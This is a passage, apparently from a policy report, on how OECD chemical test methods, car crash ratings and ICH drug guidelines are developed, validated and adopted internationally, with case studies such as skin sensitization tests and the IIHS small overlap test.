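Tyl, who had directed the disputed studies, objected in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that her critics had ignored the different purposes of the two kinds of research. Exploratory studies look for new effects with new methods, while guideline studies measure effects that scientists have already validated for judging risk. vom Saal and Myers replied in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices* (2010) that more than 200 government-funded animal studies had found effects at low doses and that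 no industry-funded study had. *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making* (2012) rejects sorting the evidence by funding source, arguing that academic scientists also depend on funders and have their own biases.

The pattern in funding is suspicious, but it does not show which studies are right. Peer review, which the critics prefer, would probably have missed IBT's invented weights, since a journal's reviewers usually see the finished article and not the raw data. The critics did not want industry-funded studies to stop following GLP, and in a later letter Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) wrote that they had no quarrel with its original aim of making fraud less likely. They objected to regulators treating GLP as proof that a study was valid.

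US agencies then tried to resolve the dispute with a joint experiment, CLARITY-BPA, which began in 2012. An FDA laboratory gave rats a wide range of BPA doses in a two-year GLP study and supplied animals and tissue to 14 university groups, which applied their own methods. When the main study's results came out in 2018, the FDA saw few effects and no convincing pattern across the doses, and it concluded that authorized uses of BPA were safe. Several of the university scientists still disagreed with the FDA about which effects should count. They pointed to effects at the lowest dose, including mammary tumors in the GLP study itself, and argued that a hormone-like chemical does not necessarily do more harm at higher doses.

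MAD does not oblige regulators to prefer GLP studies. The 1997 act expressly allows countries to use data from other scientifically valid methods. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, mainly because university researchers had reported changes in the immune cells of mice. But MAD guarantees that studies following its rules will be accepted abroad, which a company paying for tests will naturally want. A more sensitive measurement gets the same guarantee only after countries have written it into a Test Guideline.

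## How a new chemical test method is validated and adopted

A new method becomes an OECD Test Guideline only when the national coordinators agree on it by consensus. According to the OECD's *National co-ordinators of the Test Guidelines programme*, the coordinators represent the regulatory authorities of the countries in the MAD system and meet once a year. Each country can therefore object to a method before having to accept foreign data produced with it.

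A company, university or agency that has developed a method first needs a national coordinator to propose it. The proposal form covers the regulatory need the method meets, whether it would replace an existing guideline, how far validation has gone and whether patents or other rights restrict its use. The coordinators accept the project into their work plan, reject it or ask for more information. One or more countries then work with a group of experts to examine the evidence and draft the guideline. The coordinators comment in writing, and the cycle repeats until the draft is ready for approval. Industry, environmental and animal protection groups also comment, but governments decide whether to approve the draft.

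The OECD estimates that this stage typically takes one and a half to three years. Ideally, the developer has refined and validated the method before it starts, and that work can cost several hundred thousand euros.

### Reliability and relevance

The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* (2005), known as Guidance Document 34, sets the standard for validation. A method must be reliable, meaning that the same protocol gives the same results within one laboratory, between laboratories and over time. It must also be relevant, meaning that it correctly measures or predicts the effect of concern, because a test that gave a positive result for every chemical would be reliable but could not distinguish dangerous chemicals from safe ones.

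Developers usually show that a method is reliable with a ring trial, in which several laboratories run the same test on the same samples. Governments have begun to run similar joint exercises on AI models. Guidance Document 34 considers three or four laboratories enough for many ring trials, since adding more raises the cost without necessarily improving the science. Someone outside the testing team codes the samples so that the staff do not know what they are testing. The laboratories receive safety information in sealed envelopes and must explain in writing why they opened one. Independent scientists then review the study and must have access to all the data.

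Countries took nine years to agree on OECD Guidance Document 34, from a 1996 workshop in Solna, Sweden, to publication in 2005. They decided in 2023 to revise it. The new version will give clearer criteria for when a method is ready for validation and cover combinations of methods, according to *Update to OECD Guidance Document 34 on the validation of methods* (2026), a conference program from the European Society of Toxicology In Vitro. The drafters expect to finish in 2027.

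### From guinea pigs to mice

Skin sensitization tests show how the procedure works over several decades. A skin sensitizer is a chemical that can make a person allergic to it. The first contact primes the immune system, and a later contact causes a rash.

Toxicologists began using guinea pigs to test whether chemicals cause skin allergies in the 1930s. They expose the animals to a chemical, wait, expose them again and look for redness. The common versions use 20 animals per group and take about a month, and the result depends on a technician's judgment of how red the skin is. One version also uses an additive that stimulates the immune system and harms the animals.

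The mouse local lymph node assay detects the immune system's initial priming to a chemical, rather than the rash that later exposure can cause. Technicians apply the chemical to the ears of mice and use a radioactive marker to measure how much the immune cells in the nearby lymph nodes multiply. The chemical counts as a sensitizer if the cells multiply at least three times as much as in mice not given the chemical.

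Researchers had published work on the mouse test by 1989. In 1997, scientists from Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Zeneca asked a US interagency committee to evaluate it as a full substitute for guinea pig tests and supplied results for 209 chemicals. The mouse test agreed with guinea pig tests on 86% of the 126 chemicals with data from both. Each agreed with human data 72% of the time, so the mouse test was about as accurate as the test it would replace, though neither was especially accurate. An independent panel supported it unanimously, and three US agencies accepted it in October 1999. The OECD sent a draft guideline to its members in November 2000 and adopted it in April 2002.

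### Replacing the mouse

By 2012 scientists had described the main steps by which a chemical causes a skin allergy. The chemical binds to proteins in the skin, skin cells react, dendritic cells carry the signal to the lymph nodes, and immune cells called T cells multiply there. Laboratories could then test for some of these steps without using animals.

In 2015 the OECD adopted methods for the first two steps. One measures how much of a protein fragment a chemical uses up. The other, KeratinoSens, uses skin cells engineered to produce a light-emitting enzyme when they react to the chemical. A test for the third step followed in 2016. The coordinators did not accept any of the three as a complete replacement for the mouse test, since each covers only part of the process. *Application of Defined Approaches to Assess Skin Sensitization Potency of Isothiazolinone Compounds* points out that even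 together they leave out the T cells and the rash itself. They also do not measure how the body absorbs or breaks down the chemical.

Guideline 497, adopted in June 2021, combines them. In its simplest version, called "2 out of 3", two matching results from the three tests decide whether a chemical is a sensitizer. Because the rule leaves nothing to expert judgment, regulators in different countries reach the same classification from the same results, which matters if they are bound to accept each other's data.

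Work on the guideline took about three and a half years after a special session of the coordinators in December 2017, and individual countries' concerns shaped the result. Germany, Switzerland and industry representatives studied measurements that fall close to the line between positive and negative. The experts agreed that such a measurement should not count by default, which reduced false negatives but left 34 of 168 reference chemicals without a conclusion, according to the OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026). Another version of the approach relied on a commercial computer program, so the experts asked for an alternative that uses the OECD's own software.

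In 2025 the OECD updated Test Guideline 497 with a way to estimate the dose from which regulators can calculate a safe level of exposure. This made the guideline useful for assessing risk as well as hazard. Switzerland proposed a second model for the same purpose, which was open for comment from 25 November 2025 to 16 January 2026, according to the OECD's *Second commenting round on the draft Updated Test Guideline 497* (2025). The OECD adopted the model later in 2026.

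The guideline could be widely used. When it came out, the European Chemicals Agency knew of more than 14,000 substances on the EU market with some sign of a sensitization concern, according to Citeline's trade-press report *ECHA*.

### One ring trial in numbers

In Epi2SensA, one of the newest methods for the second step, technicians apply a chemical to laboratory-grown human skin tissue and measure the activity of four genes. *Validation of the Epi2SensA Method Using the EpiDerm™ Model* (Pellevoisin, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that ran in the United States, Germany and Japan from June 2024 to August 2025.

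The trial used 20 coded substances, 14 of them sensitizers. Three laboratories tested all 20, repeating 12 of them three times to check whether each laboratory's own results were consistent. A fourth ran short of resources and tested only eight.

Three measures describe how often the test was right. Sensitivity is the share of sensitizers it correctly identified, specificity is the share of non-sensitizers it correctly identified, and balanced accuracy is the average of the two.

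| Measure | Original rules | Changed rules | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within laboratories | 63.9% | 83.3% | 80% |
| Agreement between laboratories | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 88.1% | 85% |
| Specificity | 66.6% | 88.9% | 65% |
| Balanced accuracy | 78.6% | 88.5% | none given |

The method failed on reliability at first, and the study's managers then made two changes. They accepted results from tissue in which at least 60% of the cells had survived, instead of 80%, and they called a substance a sensitizer only if at least two genes responded, instead of one. With these changes, the three main laboratories correctly identified sensitizers in 37 of 42 cases and non-sensitizers in 16 of 18.

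The second set of figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the managers chose the new rules after seeing how the original ones had performed on the same 20 substances. Some of the improvement may come from fitting the rules to those substances. Under Guidance Document 34, a method should have its decision rules before a formal trial starts. Testing the new rules on a fresh set of coded substances would have been a better check. The company that makes the tissue also led the trial. The OECD nevertheless added Epi2SensA to its guideline on skin cell tests in 2026 (Slankster-Schmierer, 2026, *OECD Releases 2026 Test Guideline Updates*).

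Epi2SensA is a variant of EpiSensA, which the OECD had adopted in 2024. A practical reason to want a variant was that EpiSensA uses tissue available mainly in Japan. A method is of limited use as an international standard if laboratories elsewhere cannot easily buy the materials.

### Scoring a new method against an imperfect one

The reference answers for those 20 substances came from the mouse test. If the mouse test is wrong about a substance, a new method that gets it right is marked wrong.

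For Guideline 497, experts also compared the methods with tests on human volunteers.

| Method | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse test | Humans | 94% | 22% | 58% |
| "2 out of 3", clear results only | Humans | 89% | 88% | 88% |
| "2 out of 3", all results | Humans | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| "2 out of 3", clear results only | Mouse test | 82% | 85% | 84% |

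The mouse test's figures cover 56 chemicals and are consistent with a set of 47 human sensitizers, of which the test found 44, and nine non-sensitizers, of which it correctly identified two. A new method that classified all 56 chemicals correctly would still appear to make errors if it were judged against the mouse test. It would agree with 44 of the mouse test's 51 positives, for an apparent sensitivity of 86%, and with only two of its five negatives, for an apparent specificity of 40%. Its apparent balanced accuracy would be 63%.

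With so few non-sensitizers, adding or removing one would change these figures a lot. The human data are also limited. The experts collected 2,277 tests on volunteers, but about 73% of the usable results did not establish whether the chemical was a sensitizer, mainly because most tests used a single dose. Many of those doses were low, possibly because researchers had ethical concerns about giving healthy people an allergy, according to *A database of human predictive patch test data for skin sensitization*.

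The animal tests do not always agree with each other either. *Prediction of Skin Sensitization with a Particle Swarm Optimized Support Vector Machine* compares mouse and guinea pig results for 92 chemicals and finds that they match for 82, or 89%, which it treats as roughly the accuracy of the experiments themselves. A new method that agrees with the mouse test more often than that may only be copying its errors. One of the combined approaches in Guideline 497 includes software trained on animal data. It correctly identifies 93% of human sensitizers but only 44% of non-sensitizers, a pattern similar to that of the mouse test.

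An imperfect reference can also lead regulators to restrict a good method. The non-animal tests seemed to miss more sensitizers among chemicals that dissolve in fat, so the guideline for the dendritic cell test told users to disregard negative results for such chemicals. Denmark suggested that these chemicals dissolved too poorly in the watery test liquid to reach the cells, but most of those that the cell tests missed had poisoned the cells, so they must have reached them. Natsch, Kleinstreuer and Asturiol (2023), in *Reduced specificity for the local lymph node assay for lipophilic chemicals*, used human data to show that the mouse test gives significantly more false alarms for fat-soluble chemicals, which offers a different explanation for the apparent misses. Natsch works for Givaudan, a fragrance company with an interest in fewer false alarms, but the other two work for a US government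 program and the European Commission.

Regulators have not settled how closely a new method's results should have to match those from animal tests. The national coordinators gave mixed answers on this point when the OECD consulted them before a workshop in December 2022, according to the OECD's *Report on the WNT Workshop how to prepare the Test Guidelines Programme* (2023).

### Is the process too slow?

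| Method | First published or developed | Validation | OECD adoption | Years from earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse lymph node assay | by 1989 | US review, 1997–1999 | 2002 | 13 |
| KeratinoSens | 2010 | Ring trial, 2009–2010 | 2015 | 6 |
| "2 out of 3" | 2012 | Expert review, 2018–2021 | 2021 | 9 |
| EpiSensA | 2013 | 2023 | 2024 | 11 |
| Epi2SensA | variant of EpiSensA | Ring trial, 2024–2025 | 2026 | 2 |

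During the years it takes to validate and adopt a new method, laboratories keep using animals and regulators go without what may be a better test. Kovatch, then the US national coordinator, noted the long review and approval process in *Updates to OECD Guidance Document 34* (2024). Some people want to make ring trials optional.

The case for keeping these requirements is that once a method is adopted, regulators have to accept its results from abroad. They therefore have good reason to insist beforehand on strong evidence and a say in the decision. If countries lost confidence in the guidelines, they might start asking for their own tests again.

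Ring trials also reveal faults that a single laboratory would miss. *Validation of the Electrophilic Allergen Screening Assay* (Reinke, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a chemical test for the first step of sensitization. One of the four laboratories got higher readings on the right side of its test plates than on the left because of how its instrument responded to the strength of a fluorescent ingredient. The organizers changed the protocol so that each laboratory could adjust the amount. The four laboratories then agreed on 85% of the results. The test's specificity was 76%, just short of the required 80%.

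Other steps often take longer than the ring trial. The KeratinoSens trial took less than a year, but adoption came about five years later. In the trial that Reinke and colleagues describe, the preliminary phase began in April 2019 and the laboratories finished by 2022 despite a pause during the pandemic, but the full paper did not appear until June 2026. Dropping ring trials would therefore probably save less time than their critics hope, and it would remove the evidence that other countries most need.

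Money and preparation look like better targets. The coordinators have called on countries to urgently find resources to show that methods developed in one laboratory work in others. Reusing earlier work also helps. Epi2SensA took only two years because the OECD had already published a list of reference substances and minimum scores for methods similar to EpiSensA.

Pressure to move faster is growing in the US and the EU. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing requirements for monoclonal antibodies, which are medicines made from immune proteins, and for other drugs. In 2023 the European Commission committed to a roadmap for ending animal tests in chemical safety assessment, which it planned to publish in early 2026. The EU updated its list of accepted test methods in January 2026 to bring it closer to the OECD's, according to APA Engineering, a compliance vendor.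 The OECD's 2026 updates include new guidelines for non-animal tests of damage to genes and interference with a hormone receptor.

A government can accept a new method without waiting for the OECD, but its decision does not bind other governments. A company that sells a chemical in several countries may still have to run the mouse test for the others.

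## Consumer crash ratings, from 1979

Crash tests for car buyers spread less formally than the OECD's chemical test methods. One program published its methods and results, others copied or adapted them, and no treaty required anyone to accept anyone else's data.

The US regulator NHTSA began the first New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1979. It ran a more severe version of the frontal crash test in the American safety standard and published the results for each model. In a legal compliance test, a car passes or fails and the public rarely sees the measurements. Euro NCAP followed in 1997, and Australia, Japan, South Korea, China, Latin America and Southeast Asia have programs too. Global NCAP, set up in 2011, helps the programs share methods and has brought crash ratings to India and South Africa. India now has its own program, Bharat NCAP, and a proposed second version of its rules resembles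 Euro NCAP's latest ones, according to DriveSpark's *Euro NCAP Introduces Four-Stage Safety Protocols To Address Modern Driving Risks*.

Lawmakers have often required safety features after the ratings began to reward them. Euro NCAP began giving points for seat belt reminders in 2003, and a UN Regulation made reminders compulsory on new cars in 2019.

### Who pays for the tests

The U.S. government runs the American program. Euro NCAP is a partnership whose members have included six national governments, the government of Catalonia, motoring clubs, a consumer organization and a research center that works for insurers. Carmakers are not members, but they supply the cars, and soon after the first results they began to sponsor tests of their own models. One rating uses up about seven cars, according to *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, a report by Bäumer,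 Hautzinger and Pfeiffer for Germany's highway research institute. Autocar Professional's *Crash testing helps save 78,000 lives over past 20 years in Europe* reports that Euro NCAP spent more than €160 million and published over 630 ratings in its first 20 years, which works out to roughly €250,000 per rating. Carmakers thus help pay for tests of their own cars, as they do in type approval, but they cannot choose a more lenient organization to issue the Euro NCAP rating.

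In the United States, insurers run a second set of ratings through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They benefit from fewer injuries because they pay the claims.

### From a crash to a number of stars

Euro NCAP's original rating for adult occupants is the easiest to follow. In the frontal test, part of the car's front hits a barrier at 64 km/h, faster than in the legal test. The barrier's face crushes as another car would. Instruments in the dummies record, among other things, how sharply the head and chest slow down, and Euro NCAP converts the readings into a score of up to 16 points. The side test, in which a moving barrier strikes a stationary car, adds up to 18 more.

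A car's total points determine its star rating, with boundaries at 8, 16, 24 and 32 points. A car with 11 points for frontal impact and 12 for side impact has 23 in total and gets three stars. Two more points would earn it a fourth star, but a car with 31 points also gets four. The fifth star became available only in 2000. A car that barely meets the legal requirements would probably get one star or none.

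In 2009 Euro NCAP merged its separate ratings for adults, children and pedestrians into a single rating that also covered driver-assistance systems. It converted the points in each area into a percentage and based the stars on the weighted average of those percentages, subject to a minimum in every area. Carmakers had resisted costly changes to protect pedestrians. Once a poor pedestrian score could lower a car's overall star rating, the share of cars with good pedestrian protection rose noticeably.

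### The Rover 100

Euro NCAP published its first results, for seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars out of four, and four other models got two. The Rover 100, a top seller in Britain, got one (Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*). In its test, the dummy's head missed the airbag and hit the front pillar (What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*). Sales collapsed, and Rover withdrew the car about six months later (Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*), although it had remained legal to sell.

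Carmakers attacked the tests, arguing that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that nobody could make a four-star car. Volvo's S40 earned four stars five months later, according to the AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Some manufacturers, including Renault, then began to advertise their stars. Renault's Laguna became the first five-star car in 2001.

### Do more stars mean fewer injuries?

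Comparing injury counts in high- and low-rated cars would be misleading, because heavy cars protect their own occupants better in a collision and some cars crash at higher speeds. *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) accounted for the differences in speed by comparing the two drivers in the same collision. They used Swedish police reports of car-to-car crashes from January 1994 to March 2000. For each star level, they divided the number of crashes that injured the rated car's driver by the number that injured the other driver.

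The data included 59 crashes involving a four-star car in which at least one driver was seriously or fatally injured. Both drivers were injured this badly in 20 of them, only the four-star car's driver in 11, and only the other driver in 28. The ratio of injured drivers of four-star cars to injured drivers of the other vehicles was therefore 31 to 48, or 0.65. For two-star cars, it was 135 to 146, or 0.92.

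Weight explains part of the gap. The three-star cars were on average about 150 kilograms heavier than the cars they collided with, and removing the effect of weight raised their ratio from 0.61 to 0.75. Lie and Tingvall concluded that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two or none, but that figure seems to include the benefit of the car's own weight. By their numbers, with the effect of weight removed, the risk of serious or fatal injury was lower than in two-star cars by 16% in three-star cars and 21% in four-star cars. They found no difference in minor injuries.

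Later Swedish research used more crashes. *Developments in car crash safety and comparisons between results from Euro NCAP*, a 2019 conference paper by Kullgren, Axelsson and colleagues, repeated a comparison that Kullgren's group first published in 2010.

| Study | Cars compared | Serious or fatal injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie and Tingvall, 2002 | 3 or 4 stars with 2 or none | about 30% lower | not given |
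| Kullgren and colleagues, 2010 | 5 stars with 2 | 23% lower (±8) | 68% lower (±32) |
| Kullgren and colleagues, 2019 | 5 stars with 2 | 22% lower (±4) | 40% lower (±16) |

Not every study has found that higher-rated cars protect their occupants better. An analysis of 1,259 front-seat occupants in British frontal crashes from 1996 to 2008 found no significant link between Euro NCAP scores and death or severe injury, but its margins of error were wide enough to allow for a substantial benefit. In German data that Bäumer and colleagues review, four-star cars did better than two-star cars, but three-star cars did not do significantly better than two-star cars.

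The Swedish evidence is stronger because of its size and paired design, but other explanations remain possible. Lie and Tingvall warned that companies that care about safety tend to do well in the tests anyway, so the ratings may partly identify safety-conscious manufacturers. The cars that collide with five-star models also differ from those that collide with two-star models. However, Bäumer and colleagues point out that the Swedish analysis did not make full use of the pairing, so it may have understated the effect. These studies cover drivers in two-car collisions, so they provide little evidence about passengers or about cars that hit trees. A higher rating probably goes with fewer severe injuries on average, but it does not reliably predict how any one model will perform.

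A rating also describes protection only at the speed of the test. ADAC, a German motoring club and Euro NCAP member, crashed a top-rated Renault Laguna at 80 km/h instead of 64, with about 56% more energy. The driver dummy's chest hit the steering wheel despite the seat belt, according to Motor Authority's *ADAC 50mph crash test shows weaknesses even in top rated cars*. Any car has a speed above which it no longer protects its occupants well. Lie and Tingvall looked for a more worrying pattern, in which designing a car for a fast crash makes it less protective in slower ones, and did not find it within the range they could study.

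### Strengthening only the side that the test hits

Automotive Fleet's *Acura TL, Volvo S60 Draw Top Ratings* reported that by 2012 nearly every new car did well in the existing IIHS tests. Buyers could no longer use the tests to tell cars apart, and AI benchmarks have the same problem once most models score near the top. Drivers of cars that did well in the tests were still dying in frontal crashes, and in about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them, only the outer edge of the car's front took the impact.

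IIHS therefore introduced the small overlap test. A car hits a rigid barrier at 64.4 km/h, and the barrier overlaps 25% of the car's width on the driver's side. The car's main energy-absorbing structures are closer to its center, so the barrier often misses them. Engineers rate how far the structure intrudes into the cabin, what the dummy's instruments record and how well the belt and airbags control the dummy's movement. Under IIHS's *Small Overlap Rating Protocol* (2012), for example, a car gets a demerit if the steering wheel moves more than 10 centimeters sideways.

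Of the first 11 cars tested, all luxury or near-luxury models, only three were rated "good" or "acceptable", the top two ratings. Four were "marginal", and four, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4, were "poor" (Claims Journal, 2012). By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models in response, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a "good" rating.

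IIHS next ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating again, and that the Toyota RAV4 would have rated poor. The RAV4's structure pushed 13 inches (33 centimeters) further into the cabin than in the driver-side test, and its door came open. The Nissan Rogue's door hinge pillar tore off. Both cars had visibly different structures on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but also did worse on the passenger's side, so inspectors could not have found the problem in these two by looking.

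This was not simply cheating, because IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, and every car on the road has a driver. But the engineers also ran an older frontal test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. IIHS attributes this to programs in countries that drive on the left, which run that test on the other side, so a carmaker that sells worldwide has to protect both. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test. Slight differences between several programs' tests had therefore protected passengers in a way that a single shared test would not have.

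IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. The midsize cars in the first group had no serious structural weakness on that side, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). By 2023 virtually every model was rated good on both sides, compared with about 10% on the driver's side when the program began.

The changes seem to have helped in real crashes. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjustment for vehicle type, weight and the driver's age and sex (IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023)). American crash records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the figure covers all frontal crashes. The benefit in small overlap crashes, which the test imitates, is probably larger.

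IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements in response to five of its tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. It values those lives at $538 billion, nearly 900 times what insurers paid to fund the institute. Both numbers deserve caution because IIHS is judging its own program and assumes that the share of good-rated cars would not have risen without the tests, although new laws and technology would surely have raised it somewhat. The comparison with funding also omits what carmakers spent redesigning their cars. Even if the tests deserve credit for only a tenth of the lives, their benefit would still look large relative to their cost.

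### Changing the test when most cars pass

Rating programs can add, toughen or drop a test without the votes and waiting periods required by the 1958 Agreement. IIHS stopped testing roof strength in 2022 because the US government had adopted similar requirements. The same year, it added a dummy in the back seat to its oldest frontal test, which had rated protection only for the driver.

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol is its largest revision since 2009, according to Euro NCAP (2025). Its four areas now follow the stages of a crash: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety, which includes helping rescuers. Each area is scored separately, and a car needs a minimum score in all four to get five stars. Autocar's *New NCAP crash tests target "annoying" ADAS, reward buttons* reports that some changes respond to drivers' complaints about annoying warnings. For the first time,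 testers also check on public roads whether a car identifies speed limits correctly (ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026)). Like the road emissions test that the EU introduced after the Volkswagen case, this makes it harder to design a system that works only on a test track.

Most cars still get five stars. *Euro NCAP 2026* (Hesse, 2026) reports that the first two cars tested under the new rules both got five, as did nine of the ten in the results of 18 November 2026. The other, the Nissan Leaf, got four. These ratings don't show that the revision failed, because manufacturers know the rules in advance and design for them. From 2009 to 2019, 70% of models got five stars and the yearly average stayed near 4.5. Bäumer and colleagues attribute this to cars improving about as fast as the tests got harder.

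Frequent revision makes ratings from different years hard to compare. Five stars in 2010 reflected a lower standard than five stars today, and Bäumer and colleagues needed a panel of experts to convert old results to 2020 standards. Partly for this reason, a Euro NCAP rating normally expires after six or seven years (The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026*).

### Different ratings for similar cars

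In Latin NCAP's first results, published in 2010, many models did badly in the frontal crash test even though their manufacturers routinely earned five stars in Europe. Some had the same name as a European model but a different structure and less safety equipment. A buyer in Brazil could therefore learn little from a European rating, even for a car with the same name.

Ratings also differ because the programs measure different things. Rollover resistance counts in the United States and South Korea but hardly anywhere else. Euro NCAP includes automatic emergency braking in its star ratings, while the American program has listed such technology separately. The Southeast Asian program gives priority to blind-spot detection because the region has many motorcycles. Critics object that programs use different speeds, barriers and dummies even to simulate the same crash, which adds to carmakers'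 costs without an obvious benefit to buyers. Some programs have voluntarily become more alike. Australia and New Zealand's joint program aligned its tests with Euro NCAP's in 2018 and has adopted the four-stage system for 2026, according to CarExpert's *2026 ANCAP safety protocols are here*.

A bad rating, however, does not take a car off the market. The Rover 100 disappeared because buyers switched to better-rated cars. In Latin America, where governments could not agree on realistic minimum requirements, zero-star cars were still on sale years after the first tests.

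## Pharmaceutical guidelines and the common application dossier, from 1990

Unlike crash-rating programs, drug regulators can keep a product off the market. In the 1980s, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States used that power separately, so a company that wanted to sell a new drug in all three often had to repeat its tests to satisfy each regulator.

Stability studies were the most urgent problem, according to ICH, the body regulators and companies created to solve it. In a stability study, a company stores samples of a drug at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals to find out how long the drug keeps. The three regions had different requirements, so companies ran several studies for one drug. Safety tests also differed. Kojima and Kasamatsu (2015), in *Regulatory science*, a record of a Japanese symposium, report that in the early 1990s regulators often could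 not accept another region's results on genetic damage because laboratories followed different protocols.

In April 1990 regulators and industry associations from the three regions met in Brussels and founded ICH, at first called the International Conference on Harmonisation. The six founding parties were a regulator and an association of research-based drug companies from each region. The regulators were the European Commission, Japan's health ministry and the US FDA. EUPATI's *International Council on Harmonisation (ICH)*, a course for patients, credits the Commission with initiating ICH and lists fewer duplicate clinical trials among ICH's aims.

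As in the UN's work on vehicles, companies contributed expertise and helped write the rules for their own products. Critics later charged that ICH had weakened those rules. Patients had no seat in ICH, but the founding regulators thought the World Health Organization could best represent them, and it became an observer.

ICH's early guidelines reduced testing. They shortened long-term toxicity studies in animals other than rodents from 12 months to nine. They also let companies replace a two-year cancer study of at least 500 ordinary mice with a six-month study of fewer than half as many genetically modified mice.

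### How ICH writes a guideline

Once a year, any member or observer can propose a topic. If the Assembly of all members and observers endorses it in June, a small group has about two months to write a concept paper describing the problem. The group also writes a business plan that weighs the costs and benefits of a common rule. An expert working group then takes over. Originally, each of the six founding parties named a topic leader and a deputy to the expert working group, according to VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH* (2017). Other members and observers can now nominate experts too.

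The guideline then goes through five steps:

1. Experts from regulators and industry agree on a technical document, and the topic leaders sign it.
2. All ICH members, including the industry associations, seek consensus on the document. The regulators alone then adopt it as a draft guideline.
3. Each regulator invites public comments in its own country or region, and the working group revises the draft in response.
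4. The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final guideline.
5. Each regulator puts the guideline into effect at home.

Industry's formal consent is needed only until midway through step 2. Its experts stay in the working group and help revise the draft after the public comments, but their associations have no vote on the final text. Regulators have had the final say since a reform in 2012. Industry probably has more influence through the first draft than through votes, because later discussion starts from a text that company experts helped to write.

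Working groups do much of their negotiating in person, meeting for a week twice a year. In the evenings, the delegations discuss which groups are not making progress. A rapporteur leads each group's scientific discussion, and since 2015 a regulatory chair has made sure the group follows its procedure and timetable. In May 2021 ICH had 759 experts in 34 working groups, and 58% of them came from the founding members and the Canadian and Swiss regulators, which have permanent seats.

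### How long guidelines take

| Guideline | Subject | Work began | Adopted | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q13 | Making drugs in a continuous process instead of batches | 2018 | 2022 | 4 |
| S5, third revision | Animal tests for harm to reproduction | 2015 | 2020 | 5 |
| E6, third revision | Conduct of clinical trials | 2018 | 2025 | 7 |
| S1B, first revision | When a two-year cancer test in rats is unnecessary | 2012 | 2022 | 10 |

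The starting date for E6 is the date of the paper in which ICH first set out the planned revision, so the drafting itself took less time. The group on continuous manufacturing had planned to finish in three years, but the pandemic disrupted its meetings.

The rat guideline took longest because ICH tested the proposed change before adopting it. Regulators normally wanted a two-year rat study for any drug that patients would take for more than six months. The working group suspected that shorter toxicity studies, together with knowledge of how the drug acts in the body, could often predict the result. It collected predictions for drugs whose rat studies were not yet finished, then compared them with the results. This took eight to nine years, but it was a stronger check than a review of old studies because nobody could adjust a prediction to fit a known result. Under the revised guideline,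 companies can omit the rat study for some drugs.

A revision can also take a long time after most of the drafting is done. ICH issued its draft of a new stability guideline, Q1, in April 2025 and published the final version on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing*. Stability testing, which had seemed the most urgent problem in 1990, still occupied a working group 36 years later, though by then the group was updating a common rule.

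### From guideline to national requirement

ICH cannot impose its guidelines. Its articles of association commit member regulators to implementing them, but each regulator does so through its own legal instruments.

In the EU, the committee for human medicines at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopts the text as a European guideline. The FDA publishes it as guidance and announces it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. FDA guidance does not legally bind companies, which may use another method if it satisfies the law. But a company that does so has to persuade the reviewers that its method is good enough, so most have little reason to try. The Egyptian Drug Authority uses notices to applicants, such as *Adoption of The International Council for Harmonizations (ICH); Quality Guidelines* (2026).

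No regulator can easily rewrite the text on its own. An internal FDA manual says that a substantive change after the members have signed off requires all of them to sign again. The manual also warns staff that long delays in publishing a guideline can undermine trust between the parties.

Regulators can still be slow to adopt a guideline after ICH has agreed on it. ICH adopted M7, on impurities that can damage DNA, in June 2014. The EU adopted it that September, but by December neither the United States nor Japan had done so. At the symposium that Kojima and Kasamatsu describe, a Japanese official suggested that Japan needed the time to translate the text and reconcile it with domestic rules.

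National law can be a more serious obstacle. Q12 covers changes a company makes to a drug's manufacture after approval. Critics had objected that it was incompatible with the legal framework in the EU and some other regions, according to Citeline's *Differences Put Aside As ICH Finalizes Guide On Post Approval Changes*, but ICH adopted it in November 2019. Nearly five years later, regulators were still slow to apply it, according to *Global Adoption Status and Implementation of ICH Guidelines Q12, Q2(R2), and Q14*, Lohani's report from an industry conference.

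### Four families of guidelines

ICH had 67 guidelines in 2021 and sorts them by a letter.

| Letter | Family | Guidelines in 2021 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Quality | 24 | How long a medicine keeps |
| S | Safety | 15 | Cancer tests in animals |
| E | Efficacy | 21 | How to run a clinical trial |
| M | Multidisciplinary | 7 | The common application format |

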